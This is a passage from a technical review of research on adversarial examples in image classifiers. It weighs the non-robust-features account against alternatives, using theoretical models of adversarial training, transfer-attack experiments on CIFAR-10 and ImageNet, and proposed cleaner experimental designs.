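A revised version of the paper softens this finding considerably, reporting that the network keeps 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported under PGD. The result depends heavily on ordinary training choices. In a separate comparison, the network kept 8.2% accuracy without random flips and crops of the training images and 19.5% with them. *Not So Robust After All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2023) found 20.2% under PGD at the same perturbation budget. The effect is therefore real, but much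 smaller than that of adversarial training.

| Study | Attack | Standard training on robust dataset | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garaev and colleagues | PGD, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20.2% | 75% |
| Garaev and colleagues | PGD, ℓ∞, 0.025 | 16.8% | 54% |
| Crawford and colleagues | PGD, ℓ∞, 3/255 | 42.2% | 83.2% |
| Crawford and colleagues | PGD, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 2.0% | 61.6% |

The robust dataset gave no benefit when networks trained without labels. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, contrastive networks had about 0.2% accuracy whether they had trained on the original images or the robust ones. Li and colleagues infer that robust features alone can't make a network robust, and that part of the vulnerability lies in the model itself.

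Crawford and colleagues offer a different explanation for the drop from 61.6% to 2.0%. They first considered whether the robust dataset leaves a network open to bugs. If so, most successful attacks on that network should have little effect on other networks trained the same way. They scored each attack by how far it changed the output of four such networks. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the typical difference between real images of the two classes. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1, so few of them were bugs.

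They conclude that non-robust features re-emerged during training. To check this further, they used the new network as a filter to build another dataset. Its images looked like those of the non-robust dataset, which suggests that the new network was again using incoherent, fragile patterns. On this view, an image can't be purely robust, because a feature depends on how a network processes the image as well as on what the image contains.

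This answer is reasonable at 8/255 but weaker for small attacks. At 3/255, where the gap between the two networks was already 41 points, 40.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1, so bugs may explain a fair part of that gap. The score could also be misleading if the comparison networks learned from the same constructed images, because they could share a sensitivity to some artefact of the construction that predicts nothing in real photographs.

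The reply also creates a problem for the feature account. If the features come back, the robust dataset never fully removed them, so we cannot infer from its partial success or its shortfall how robust a network without them would be.

### Entangled features

Re-emergence is easier to understand if non-robust features are often parts of robust ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, give the example of a cat's whiskers, which predict "cat" but are easier to alter with a small perturbation than the shape of the whole cat. A network trained on any dataset that shows whole cats, including a robust one, could rely on whiskers. The alternative is that non-robust features are separate statistical artefacts, unrelated to anything people see.

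To test this, they trained classifiers on mislabelled attacked images, so that only non-robust features could help. They then tested the classifiers on images filtered through an adversarially trained network, where only robust features should predict the class. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers should have done no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, those trained with random labels scored 21% to 23%, though leakage of the sort Goh measured may have helped them. Those trained with shifted labels scored 11% to 14%, barely above chance, even though the misleading visible features should have pushed them below it. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the shifted-label classifiers scored 22% to 24%, compared with 11% for guessing.

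An imperfect filter could produce the same scores by letting some separate artefacts through. The experiment therefore shows that the usual method doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of feature, and entanglement is one good explanation.

Springer and colleagues also found evidence that networks share more of their robust features than of their non-robust ones. A standard-trained network classified 58.3% of test images correctly when another standard-trained network had filtered them, but 79.9% when the filter was a network adversarially trained at a tiny ℓ2 budget of 1/16. Targeted attacks also transferred much better from these slightly robust networks than from standard ones. If a dog's nose and its fur texture both predict "dog", one network may rely on the nose and another on the fur, while both respond to the whole dog. Such differences may explain why plain PGD attacks sometimes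 transfer weakly between standard-trained networks.

### Which readings of the claim survive

Nakkiran's bugs show that non-robust features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. The claim that such features exist still stands, because the shifted-label result withstood Goh's leakage test. But Li and colleagues' work qualifies that claim, since the known non-robust features are patterns that a particular way of training can use. Many may be fragments of things that people see, so "non-robust" should not be taken to mean "meaningless".

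The claim that non-robust features suffice for attacks also stands for standard-trained classifiers under ordinary PGD. The bug dataset strengthens this claim by showing that training on mislabelled attacked images doesn't automatically teach a network to classify real ones. Quirks may still contribute to many of these attacks.

The evidence so far suggests that non-robust features are the main cause of adversarial examples in the sense that most ordinary attacks work by altering predictive patterns. The bugs are a serious problem for the further claim that most of the vulnerability would disappear without those patterns. At 8/255, an attack that avoided shared patterns still fooled a standard-trained network on 98.6% of images, one percentage point less than plain PGD. A network that had never learned non-robust features might also have fewer quirks to exploit, but none of these experiments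 produced such a network. Adversarial training is the most direct attempt to make one.

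## Why would adversarial training remove non-robust features, and does it?

Ilyas and colleagues argue informally that adversarial training stops a network from using non-robust features, but they leave open whether gradient descent will find robust features instead. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) prove that, for a small network trained on artificial images, standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training leads to a network dominated by the robust ones. Adversarial training is far less successful in practice than their theory predicts.

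### Images made of patches

The artificial images consist of patches, each a list of d numbers. Every class y has one robust feature, the vector u_y, and one non-robust feature, the vector v_y. All these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A patch contains one of its class's two features plus random noise ξ:

- robust patch: x = α · u_y + ξ
- non-robust patch: x = β · v_y + ξ

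Robust features have a strength α much larger than the strength β of non-robust features, but far more patches are non-robust. Li and Li compare the robust patches to a cat's ears or an elephant's nose, which are easy to see but fill only a small part of a picture. The non-robust patches are more like faint texture that a person would take for noise. The attacker's ℓ∞ budget ε is slightly larger than β and much smaller than α, so the attacker can replace a non-robust feature with another class's but can only weaken a robust one.

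The network has two layers. The first applies a set of filters to every patch. Each filter is a list of weights. Its response is zero if the patch doesn't match it, grows as the cube of the match when the match is weak, and grows linearly when the match is strong. The second layer adds up the responses of each class's filters to give that class's score.

Such a network can reach the same near-zero training loss whether the filters for each class point along that class's non-robust feature or its robust one. An attacker can fool the network on nearly every image in the first case, while attacks nearly always fail in the second. The training loss therefore can't explain why training produces one network rather than the other. Li and Li look for the answer in the order in which gradient descent learns the features.

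### Why standard training learns the non-robust features first

During training, each filter comes to look like A · u + B · v plus noise, where A and B measure how much of each feature the filter has learned. Both start out small and random. Because the response to a weak match is cubic, each training step changes them roughly as follows:

- A increases by η · c · A² · (sum of α³ over the robust patches)
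- B increases by η · c · B² · (sum of β³ over the non-robust patches)

Here η is the step size, and c is a common factor that shrinks to zero as the network learns to classify the training images.

In Li and Li's simulation, each image has 16 patches. One contains the robust feature, with strength 2, and 15 contain the non-robust feature, with strength 1. The sums of the cubed strengths are 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust one.

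A factor of about two has a large effect because A and B also appear squared on the right-hand side, so each grows faster as it gets larger. If they start equal, A has only about doubled when B begins to grow very rapidly. The robust feature would grow large first only if its best filter started with nearly twice the weight of the non-robust feature's best filter. Once B is large, the network classifies the training images correctly, c falls towards zero, and A stops growing while it is still small.

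Theorem 4.3 of the paper states the outcome for images with any large d. After standard training, the network F satisfies

P[ F misclassifies X ] = o(1) and P[ F misclassifies X + Δ ] = 1 − o(1)

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks towards zero as d grows. The change Δ swaps the non-robust feature in each non-robust patch for that of another class, chosen at random, and leaves the robust patches alone. It doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the same change would fool any network trained this way. That would explain why attacks transfer, at least in this model.

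### How the attack changes the outcome

Li and Li's version of adversarial training attacks each image with a single gradient step, kept within the budget, before each weight update. The attack weakens each patch, and the growth of A and B then depends on the cube of the patch's remaining strength.

At first the attack does very little, because its step is proportional to the network's gradient and an untrained network hardly responds to either feature. So the first phase resembles standard training, and the network learns the non-robust feature faster than the robust one. In the simulation, the network reached perfect accuracy on unaltered images in this phase while its robust accuracy stayed at zero.

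The second phase begins when the network has learned enough of the non-robust feature for the attack to use its full budget of 1.2. A non-robust patch has a strength of only 1, so the attack can cancel it completely. The sum for the non-robust feature then falls to zero, and B stops growing. A robust patch keeps a strength of at least 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the sum for the robust feature falls from 8 but stays at or above 0.8³, or about 0.5, and A eventually overtakes B. In the simulation, this phase began after about 150 of 1,000 training rounds, and robust accuracy then started to rise.

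The non-robust feature remains at the end of training, because B stops growing but need not shrink. In this theory, adversarial training mostly leaves non-robust features outweighed by robust ones rather than removing them. The length of the first phase may also depend on the theory's unusual attack. ℓ∞ PGD takes steps of a fixed size however small the gradient is, so it could suppress the non-robust feature from the start.

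Theorem 4.4 gives the result of adversarial training:

P[ some Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε makes F misclassify X + Δ ] = o(1)

The theorem's guarantee covers every attack within the budget, including ones much stronger than the single step used in training, so it predicts that robust error vanishes. Yet real networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 still misclassify a large share of test images under attack, often about half. The attacks that still work must succeed because of something the theory assumes away.

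### Assumptions that may fail

Several assumptions are doubtful for real images and networks:

- **Every image contains a robust feature much stronger than the budget.** A real photograph may show an animal that is small, blurred or half hidden.
- **The network can represent every robust feature.** A small network may have no filter that responds to some of them.
- **The network doesn't memorise noise.** The theorem assumes enough training images, and features strong enough, for the noise to have little influence.
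- **Robust and non-robust features are separate directions.** Springer and colleagues' experiments suggest that real ones are often entangled.
- **Single-step attacks and two layers are enough.** The deep networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way did not resist PGD.

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) analyses images with one meaningful patch and only noise elsewhere. The attack's budget is almost equal to the strength of the meaningful feature, so the attack leaves very little of it. The network then fits the attacked training images by memorising the noise in each one. Its robust error on new images is at least 1/2 − o(1), no better than guessing between the two classes. In a simulation, the network had 100% robust accuracy on its training images but 17.5% on test images, although it classified 98.5% of unaltered test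 images correctly.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) found a similar failure even when the robust features are well above the budget. In its model, some training images may have a robust feature that the network can't represent. Robust error vanishes if there are no such images, as in Theorem 4.4, but even a few make it at least 1/2 − o(1) again, because the network can fit them only by memorising their noise.

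There is some evidence that real training sets contain such images. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each design, using six kinds of robust training, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong. Out of 50,000 images, the count was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small design, and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10, a much larger one. The larger networks could learn most of the images that the smaller ones couldn't, so mislabelled or corrupted images can't be the main reason the smaller ones failed.

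The two models have different implications for the feature account, although neither contains non-robust features in the sense of Theorem 4.3. In the 2023 model, the attacker succeeds by shrinking a real feature almost to nothing. In Lee and Chung's model, the attacker pushes new images along directions that the network memorised from noise in the training images. These attacks exploit a weakness that adversarial training creates, and they are adversarial bugs because those directions predict nothing.

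### What the networks use after adversarial training

Li and Li also tested real networks with Ilyas and colleagues' filtering method. They treated images filtered through a standard-trained network as containing only non-robust features, and images filtered through an adversarially trained network as containing only robust ones. They then measured how often other networks gave these images their original labels.

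The table shows the results for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two.

| Dataset and training | No attack | Under attack | Non-robust features only | Robust features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.56% | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.41% | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
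| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.74% | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.28% | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN, standard | 96.84% | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 91.99% | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

On all three datasets, adversarial training made the network rely less on non-robust features and more on robust ones, as the theory predicts. The effect was largest on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on non-robust features alone fell to 10.88%, barely above chance. By this measure, the network stopped relying on them almost completely.

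Yet the CIFAR-10 network is the easiest of the three to attack. Among images that each network originally classified correctly, the attack succeeds on 47.7% for CIFAR-10, 36.4% for SVHN and 5.0% for MNIST. If attacks succeeded mainly because the networks still rely on these non-robust features, the CIFAR-10 network should have been the safest. This suggests that the attacks on it mostly exploit something else.

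Three datasets are too few to establish this, and they differ in other ways. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so a pen stroke can remain visible even with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Telling a cat from a dog in a tiny photograph is harder than reading a digit, and the network may have less margin for error. A better test would keep the dataset and budget fixed and vary only how much the networks rely on non-robust features.

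The more serious problem is that Li and Li extracted the non-robust features with a standard-trained network, so the test can detect only features that such networks use. An adversarially trained network might rely on other patterns, perhaps coarser ones, that a change of 8/255 can still reverse. Those patterns would also be non-robust features by definition, but the test would miss them. This is realistic because Li, Wang and colleagues found that networks trained with different methods use different non-robust features.

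A score near chance may also be misleading. The filtered images of Ilyas and colleagues combined the visible content of one photograph with the faint features of another. On such images, a network that gives most weight to visible content will score about 10% even if it still responds somewhat to the faint features, and that weak response may be enough for an attacker. Li and Li's targeted attacks, which alter one kind of feature at a time, test for this response more directly.

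Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, avoided having to extract features by choosing in advance which would be non-robust. A small network had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them, which it could do only by letting features overlap (superposition). Thirty features had a maximum strength of 6, and the other 70, the non-robust ones, had a maximum of 0.2. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly those 70 in all four versions of the experiment. In two versions, standard training dropped none.

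The match is striking, but it is weak evidence about classifiers. The network doesn't predict labels, so its features are non-robust only in the sense of being weak. The loss depends on squared errors, so leaving out a weak feature raises it about 900 times less than leaving out a strong one. Almost any pressure to drop features would therefore remove the weak ones first.

### Purifying features instead of replacing them

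The last column of the table fits Li and Li's theory less well. In the theory, a network barely learns the robust feature under standard training. But the standard-trained CIFAR-10 network already classified 61.26% of images correctly from robust features alone, and adversarial training raised this by less than seven percentage points. Some of the 61.26% may come from non-robust features that the filter did not remove. The network may also have learned robust features during standard training, but in a slightly contaminated form.

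Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, developed a theory of this kind. They model an image as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise. The dictionary has d patterns, all at right angles to one another, and only about k of them appear in any one image. The label is decided by a weighted vote of the patterns present. They prove that after standard training, the weights of many neurons look roughly like this:

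w ≈ M_j + (k/d) · (sum of all the other patterns, each with the sign of its vote)

M_j is a single, robust pattern. The second term, called a dense mixture, contains a trace of every other pattern in the dictionary. Ordinary images hardly affect this mixture because each contains few of the patterns, but an attacker can affect it by shifting all the patterns slightly at once.

Suppose d is 10,000 and k is 28. Leaving out constant factors, an ordinary image of length 1 changes the mixture's contribution by about k/d, or 0.003. An attack of the same length, aimed along the mixture, changes it by about k/√d, or 0.28. The attack's effect is about a hundred times larger, so a much smaller attack can still have a large effect.

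The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all patterns always does. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training leaves robust accuracy near zero even with unlimited training images, so overfitting is not the cause. The direction of the mixture doesn't depend on the random starting weights, so attacks should transfer between networks. Transfer alone isn't enough to distinguish this theory from Li and Li's.

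In this account, adversarial training mostly cleans the mixture out of features that the network already has, rather than learning new robust features or removing non-robust ones, and the weights change only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for their two-layer network and report similar behaviour in deep ones. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34's robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%, while the weights of most neurons kept much the same direction. But adversarial training started from the standard-trained weights, so this similarity is less surprising.

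### Averaging features that are individually robust

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found a related weakness in a different setting. The data fall into clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other and equally far from the origin. Each label covers about half of the clusters, much as the label "animal" might cover cats, dogs and birds. A network could resist large changes to its input by giving each cluster its own neuron. Gradient descent instead makes each neuron an average of the centres of all the clusters that share a label.

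With ten clusters, five per label, an attacker can exploit the averaging by moving an input slightly against all five centres of its own label and slightly towards the other five. A shift of just over a tenth of a centre's length in each of the ten directions flips the answer. Because the directions are at right angles, the total change is only about a third of a centre's length (0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32). With k clusters, the largest change the averaging network can withstand is about √k times smaller than for the best possible network.

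The problem can be fixed without adversarial training by labelling each training example with its cluster instead of its broader class. Gradient descent then learns the centres separately, and the paper proves that the network's robustness is within a constant factor of the best possible. The researchers also merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. Networks trained on all ten labels were better at telling the two groups apart under attack than networks trained on two labels, and the same was true on MNIST.

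Ten labels are not enough for full robustness, since the standard-trained CIFAR-10 network in Li and Li's table had ten labels and classified none of the attacked images correctly. Li and Li suggest that networks may also average smaller features within a class, such as the parts of an animal. Their theorem doesn't cover this, but it would be consistent with Springer and colleagues' evidence that non-robust features are often parts of robust ones.

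### Does the network need the fragile patterns?

Neither theory includes a separate set of non-robust features in the data. In both, the fragile direction is a combination of robust ones, formed by gradient descent. This conflicts with the feature account less than it may seem to, because a weighted sum of many real patterns can itself be a non-robust feature under the formal definition, as in Tsipras and colleagues' toy example. The averaged cluster centres are such a feature, and the dense mixture is at least a weak one.

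The disagreement is about why the network has these fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it uses them because they help it classify. In *Feature Purification*, the mixture contributes almost nothing to accuracy on ordinary images, so removing it should barely lower that accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the network in the table by more than nine points, which suggests that it removed patterns the network had been using. Adversarial training can lower accuracy in other ways, for instance because attacked images are harder to fit, so the drop is only moderate evidence for the feature account. The drop also counts against Theorem 4.4, which predicts almost perfect clean accuracy after adversarial training.

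## What happens when attacks target only robust or only non-robust features?

Li and Li ran two attacks on CIFAR-10 networks to find out which kind of feature adversarial examples come from. One attack was meant to alter non-robust features and the other robust features. Both rarely succeeded after adversarial training, and Li and Li concluded that adversarial examples come predominantly from non-robust features. Their results support this fairly well for standard-trained networks but suggest the opposite for adversarially trained ones.

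### Two attacks that imitate another image

Each attack starts from an image X, say of a cat, and a random image X′ from the target class, say a dog. It then searches for a small change Δ that makes a reference network represent the cat as it represents the dog:

minimise over ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255: ‖ G(X + Δ) − G(X′) ‖₂

G maps an image to the reference network's representation. The approach uses the filtering method of Ilyas and colleagues but limits how much the pixel values may change.

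The two attacks differ only in the reference network. The "non-robust" attack uses a standard-trained network, where altering fragile patterns should be the easiest way to imitate a dog. The "robust" attack uses an adversarially trained network, which should no longer rely on those patterns, so the attack has to alter sturdier ones.

Li and Li tested the altered images on two other networks, one standard-trained and one adversarially trained. Neither was used to compute the changes, so both attacks are transfer attacks. The table gives the share of images that each network assigned to the target class, over five random seeds. The reported errors are at most 1.2 percentage points, and at most 0.2 points for cars and planes on the adversarially trained network.

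| Network under attack | Attack | Cat → dog | Dog → cat | Car → plane | Plane → car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-trained | Non-robust | 71.41% | 80.36% | 54.08% | 76.74% |
| Standard-trained | Robust | 11.30% | 9.58% | 1.24% | 2.63% |
| Adversarially trained | Non-robust | 9.60% | 15.16% | 0.34% | 0.40% |
| Adversarially trained | Robust | 19.38% | 26.00% | 2.64% | 1.96% |

For the robust attack on the standard-trained network, the paper's text mistakenly gives 9.60%, 15.16%, 0.34% and 0.40%, which are the non-robust attack's results on the adversarially trained network. The correct figures are also low, so the error doesn't change the paper's conclusion.

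### The inference from low success

Li and Li state their inference very briefly. Spelled out, it seems to run like this:

1. The non-robust attack fools a standard-trained network and the robust attack mostly doesn't, so that network's weakness lies in its non-robust features.
2. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on non-robust features.
3. After adversarial training, both attacks have low success rates.
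4. Adversarial examples therefore come mainly from non-robust features.

The strongest evidence for the argument comes from the standard-trained network. Averaged over the four class pairs, the non-robust attack succeeds on 70.6% of images and the robust attack on 6.2%. The attack was made without access to this network, so quirks of a single network can't explain the 70.6% success rate. Nakkiran's bugs, by comparison, fooled a new network less than 2% of the time.

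But the two attacks are not equally strong. The robust attack's reference network was adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, the largest change the attack can make. The attack may therefore have barely shifted that network's representation, and Li and Li don't report how close either attack came to imitating its target image. So the 6.2% could mean that the standard-trained network makes little use of robust features, or that the attack hardly altered them. The second explanation is more plausible, since their standard-trained network classified 61.26% of images correctly from robust features alone.

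By definition, a robust feature still predicts the label, on average, after the worst change the attack budget allows. An attack that alters only robust features within that budget should therefore usually fail on any network, however much the network relies on them. The robust attack's failure on the standard-trained network is close to what the definition guarantees, so it adds little evidence about which features that network uses.

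Low attack success after adversarial training is even weaker evidence that the adversarial examples came from non-robust features. Adversarial training penalises a network for any sensitivity that the training attack can find, whether or not it involves a predictive pattern. If every adversarial example for a standard-trained network were a bug, adversarial training would still lower attack success, because PGD would find the bugs and the network would learn to resist them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, adversarial training lowers attack success by cleaning up features that the network keeps. We can't tell from the drop alone which of these changes caused it.

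### The order of the two attacks reverses

On the adversarially trained network, the robust attack succeeds more often than the non-robust one for all four class pairs. It succeeds about twice as often between cats and dogs, and five to eight times as often between cars and planes, where the non-robust attack rarely succeeds. These gaps are much larger than the reported errors, but if the five seeds varied only the attack, those errors don't include variation between trained networks.

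For three of the four pairs, the robust attack also became more effective after adversarial training. From dog to cat, its success rate rose from 9.58% to 26.00%. Li and Li's summary, that success rates for both attacks "remain low", omits these increases. Adversarial training cut the non-robust attack's success rate by a factor of about eleven on average, but it roughly doubled the robust attack's.

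If the attacks' names accurately describe what they target, the weakness that remains after adversarial training has more to do with robust features than with non-robust ones. This would be hard to reconcile with Li and Li's theory, in which adversarial training makes a network safe by making it rely on robust features.

This result is less of a problem for the original feature account, because the adversarially trained reference network may well use coarser patterns that still count as non-robust at 8/255. In that case, "robust attack" is a misleading name. The experiment can't distinguish this possibility from attacks that weaken truly robust features just enough to change the classification of borderline images.

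### Similar classes are easier to confuse

After adversarial training, an attack's success depends far more on the choice of classes than on the choice of attack. Between cats and dogs, the non-robust attack succeeds on 12.4% of images on average and the robust attack on 22.7%. Between cars and planes, the figures are 0.4% and 2.3%. On the standard-trained network, the non-robust attack succeeds at fairly similar rates, 75.9% for cats and dogs and 65.4% for cars and planes.

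One explanation is that cats and dogs share most of their visible features, so a network that relies on those features has little to tell them apart, and a small perturbation is enough to make it confuse them. A car has to change much more to resemble a plane. On this view, adversarial training stopped the network from relying on the non-robust features that had made it almost equally easy for an attack to target any class.

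A more mundane possible explanation is that the network already misclassified some of these images before the attack. The adversarially trained network in Li and Li's main results misclassifies 13.7% of unaltered test images, and cats and dogs are among the classes that CIFAR-10 classifiers confuse most. A cat image that the network already classified as a dog would count as a success for either attack unless Li and Li excluded it, and they don't mention doing so.

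Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) addresses this problem by plotting a baseline, the rate at which a network assigns unaltered images to the target class. Li and Li give no baseline, so a good part of the 9.60% from cat to dog could be ordinary error. Ordinary error can't explain why the robust attack does better than the non-robust one on the same network, since it would raise both figures.

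Four class pairs are also a small sample of the 90 source-target combinations that CIFAR-10's ten classes allow. The two kinds of pair that Li and Li chose behave very differently.

### How low is "low"?

The success rates after adversarial training look low partly because the attacks are weak. In a much harder test from Li and Li's main results, an untargeted attack cut the accuracy of a network with the same design and training budget from 86.28% to 45.13%. It made the network misclassify about 48% of the images it had classified correctly.

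The two feature attacks had average success rates of only 6.4% and 12.5% on the adversarially trained network. Part of the gap between these rates and those of untargeted attacks arises because a targeted attack must produce one particular class, while an untargeted attack can produce any of nine. If a targeted attack succeeded on 6% of images for each of the nine wrong classes, and never on the same image twice, an attacker free to choose the class would succeed on 54% of images. Real attacks overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but an untargeted attack can still fool a network half the time even when targeted success rates are low.

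The feature attacks also have to transfer from one network to another. PGD was much less successful against the network of Mądry and colleagues when it had to transfer, even from a copy with the same defence. The feature attacks also try to reproduce the whole representation of one particular dog, although an attacker only has to push the image across the boundary between the two classes to make a network answer "dog".

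The feature attacks had the same handicaps against the standard-trained network, but there the handicaps reduced their success much less. The non-robust attack succeeded on 70.6% of images, and the untargeted attack on all of them. After adversarial training, even the better of the two feature attacks reached only about a quarter of the untargeted rate. Most of the remaining attack success is therefore something that neither feature attack reproduced, and we can't tell from this experiment which features, if any, are behind it.

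### Attacks transfer best between networks trained alike

The biggest problem with the experiment is that each attack had an advantage on one of the networks. The non-robust attack came from a standard-trained reference network and did better on the standard-trained target. The robust attack came from an adversarially trained reference network and did better on the adversarially trained target. This held for every class pair. Averaging over the pairs makes the pattern easier to see:

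| Reference network | Standard-trained target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-trained | 70.6% | 6.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 6.2% | 12.5% |

When the reference and target networks were trained differently, the average success rate was about 6% in both directions. Perhaps attacks transfer best between networks trained the same way, whatever features the attacks alter. If so, the table would look much the same even if the labels "robust" and "non-robust" meant nothing.

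Large studies of ordinary transfer attacks have found that attacks work better when the source model, on which the attack is computed, and the target model are both defended or both undefended. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested nine untargeted attacks across 181 models. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, undefended sources lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 49.2 percentage points more than the best defended source did. Against defended targets, even the least effective defended source lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than the undefended sources did.

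The corresponding gaps in Li and Li's experiment are 64 and 6 points, a similar imbalance, but these attacks were not designed to target only robust or only non-robust features. Fenaux and colleagues found the same ordering on ImageNet, with smaller gaps of 25.1 and 1.7 points. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) also found that using robust models as sources raised attack success against robust ImageNet models by an average of 6.5 points.

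The reason may be that networks of different designs respond to more similar features as they become more robust. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) found this in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* by comparing networks using inverted images, which come from the filtering method of Ilyas and colleagues. An inverted image is made so that one network represents it like a chosen target image. If a second network also represents it like the target, the two networks must be responding to similar features.

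In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) confirmed this result for inverted images on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ordinary photographs, however, more robust networks predicted the same class as each other less often, and on CIFAR-10 their representations did not become consistently more similar. The result for inverted images matters most here because Li and Li built their attacks in the same way as those images, so the similarity gives the robust attack an advantage against any adversarially trained target.

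*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) examined which input changes two networks both ignore. On CIFAR-10, networks with related designs ignored many of the same changes if they had the same kind of training, and fewer if one had standard training and the other adversarial training. When both were adversarially trained, even networks with quite different designs ignored much the same changes.

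The effect of similar training can be compatible with the feature account. Networks trained alike may share weaknesses because they learn the same features, which is how Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer. But the confound makes it harder to infer from successful transfer whether the target relies on robust or non-robust features, because the reference network's training is a poor guide to the kind of sensitivity the two networks share.

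### Similar training is not the whole story

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* provides good evidence that standard-trained networks are not the best sources for attacks on other standard-trained networks, as they would be if similar training were all that mattered. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon used nearly the same representation-matching attack, with a budget of 16/255, and varied how robust the source network was. They measured how similarly other, standard-trained networks represented the altered image and the image it imitated, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

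The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. The source is always a ResNet-50, and the column headings give the ℓ2 budget of its adversarial training.

| Target network | 0 (standard) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.667 | 0.608 | 0.494 |
| VGG16 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.697 | 0.638 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.691 | 0.717 | 0.715 | 0.652 | 0.546 |
| ViT | 0.269 | 0.375 | 0.370 | 0.295 | 0.134 |

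Adversarial examples made on a slightly robust source network transferred better to all ten target networks than those made on a standard-trained source. Once the source's training budget reached 0.5, they transferred worse to every target than those from the standard-trained source. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* attributes this drop to very robust networks ignoring many of the features that standard-trained networks use, so attacks on them don't alter those features. This supports Li and Li's interpretation of their standard-trained network, since a reference network trained at 8/255 in ℓ∞ is probably well past the level of robustness at which transfer peaks.

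Network design also matters. In their earlier study of entangled features, Springer and colleagues found that targeted attacks computed on a standard-trained CIFAR-10 network largely failed against standard-trained networks of other designs. On ImageNet, their best attack computed on a standard-trained ResNet-50 made a newer version of the same design predict the target class on 15.3% of images. The rate was 0.4% for CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. With a slightly robust source network, these rates rose to 64.5% and 11.2%.

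Li and Li's non-robust attack did far better, with success rates of 54% to 80%. The most likely reason is that the reference and target networks had the same design, although the datasets and attack settings also differ. If so, the high success rates show that two very similar networks share fragile patterns, but they are weaker evidence that standard-trained networks in general do.

### A cleaner experiment

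A better experiment would vary the robustness of both networks in small steps. Researchers could train several designs at ℓ∞ budgets of 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, then use each network as a reference to attack every other network. If similar training explains the results, each target should be most vulnerable to attacks from references trained at its own budget. If the features matter more, some references should produce effective attacks on a range of targets, as the slightly robust ones did for Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon.

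Such a study would need three controls that Li and Li's lacks. It should count only images that the target network classified correctly before the attack, cover all 90 combinations of classes, and report how far each attack moved the representation in its own reference network. Researchers could use that distance to compare attacks that had moved the representation equally far, so an attack would not look ineffective merely because its reference network's representation was hard to move.

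Even then, researchers would have to infer the features from the networks that use them. A more direct method is to plant known features in the training images. For each class, researchers could add a faint pattern that changes pixels by up to 4/255 and a strong one that changes them by up to 32/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could replace the faint pattern with that of another class, but could only weaken the strong one. As in Li and Li's proof for standard training, the attack would need no reference network, so similarity between the training of a reference network and that of the target could not affect it.

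The researchers would then compare the swap with an unrestricted white-box attack, before and after adversarial training. If the swap stopped working after adversarial training but the white-box attack still succeeded on half of the images, those successes could not come from the planted fragile pattern. They might still come from fragile patterns that occur naturally in the photographs, so the experiment would work best on images whose natural content does not predict the label, such as photographs with randomly assigned classes.

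## How often do the strongest attacks still succeed, and is a failure to generalise to blame?

An untargeted attack fooled Li and Li's adversarially trained network on about 48% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly. For the best networks, that share is now about 21%. Much of the progress has come from training on more images, which suggests that part of the weakness is a failure to generalise, in which a network learns to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones.

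### The current records

In April 2026, the top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was still a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a network that the leaderboard does not list.

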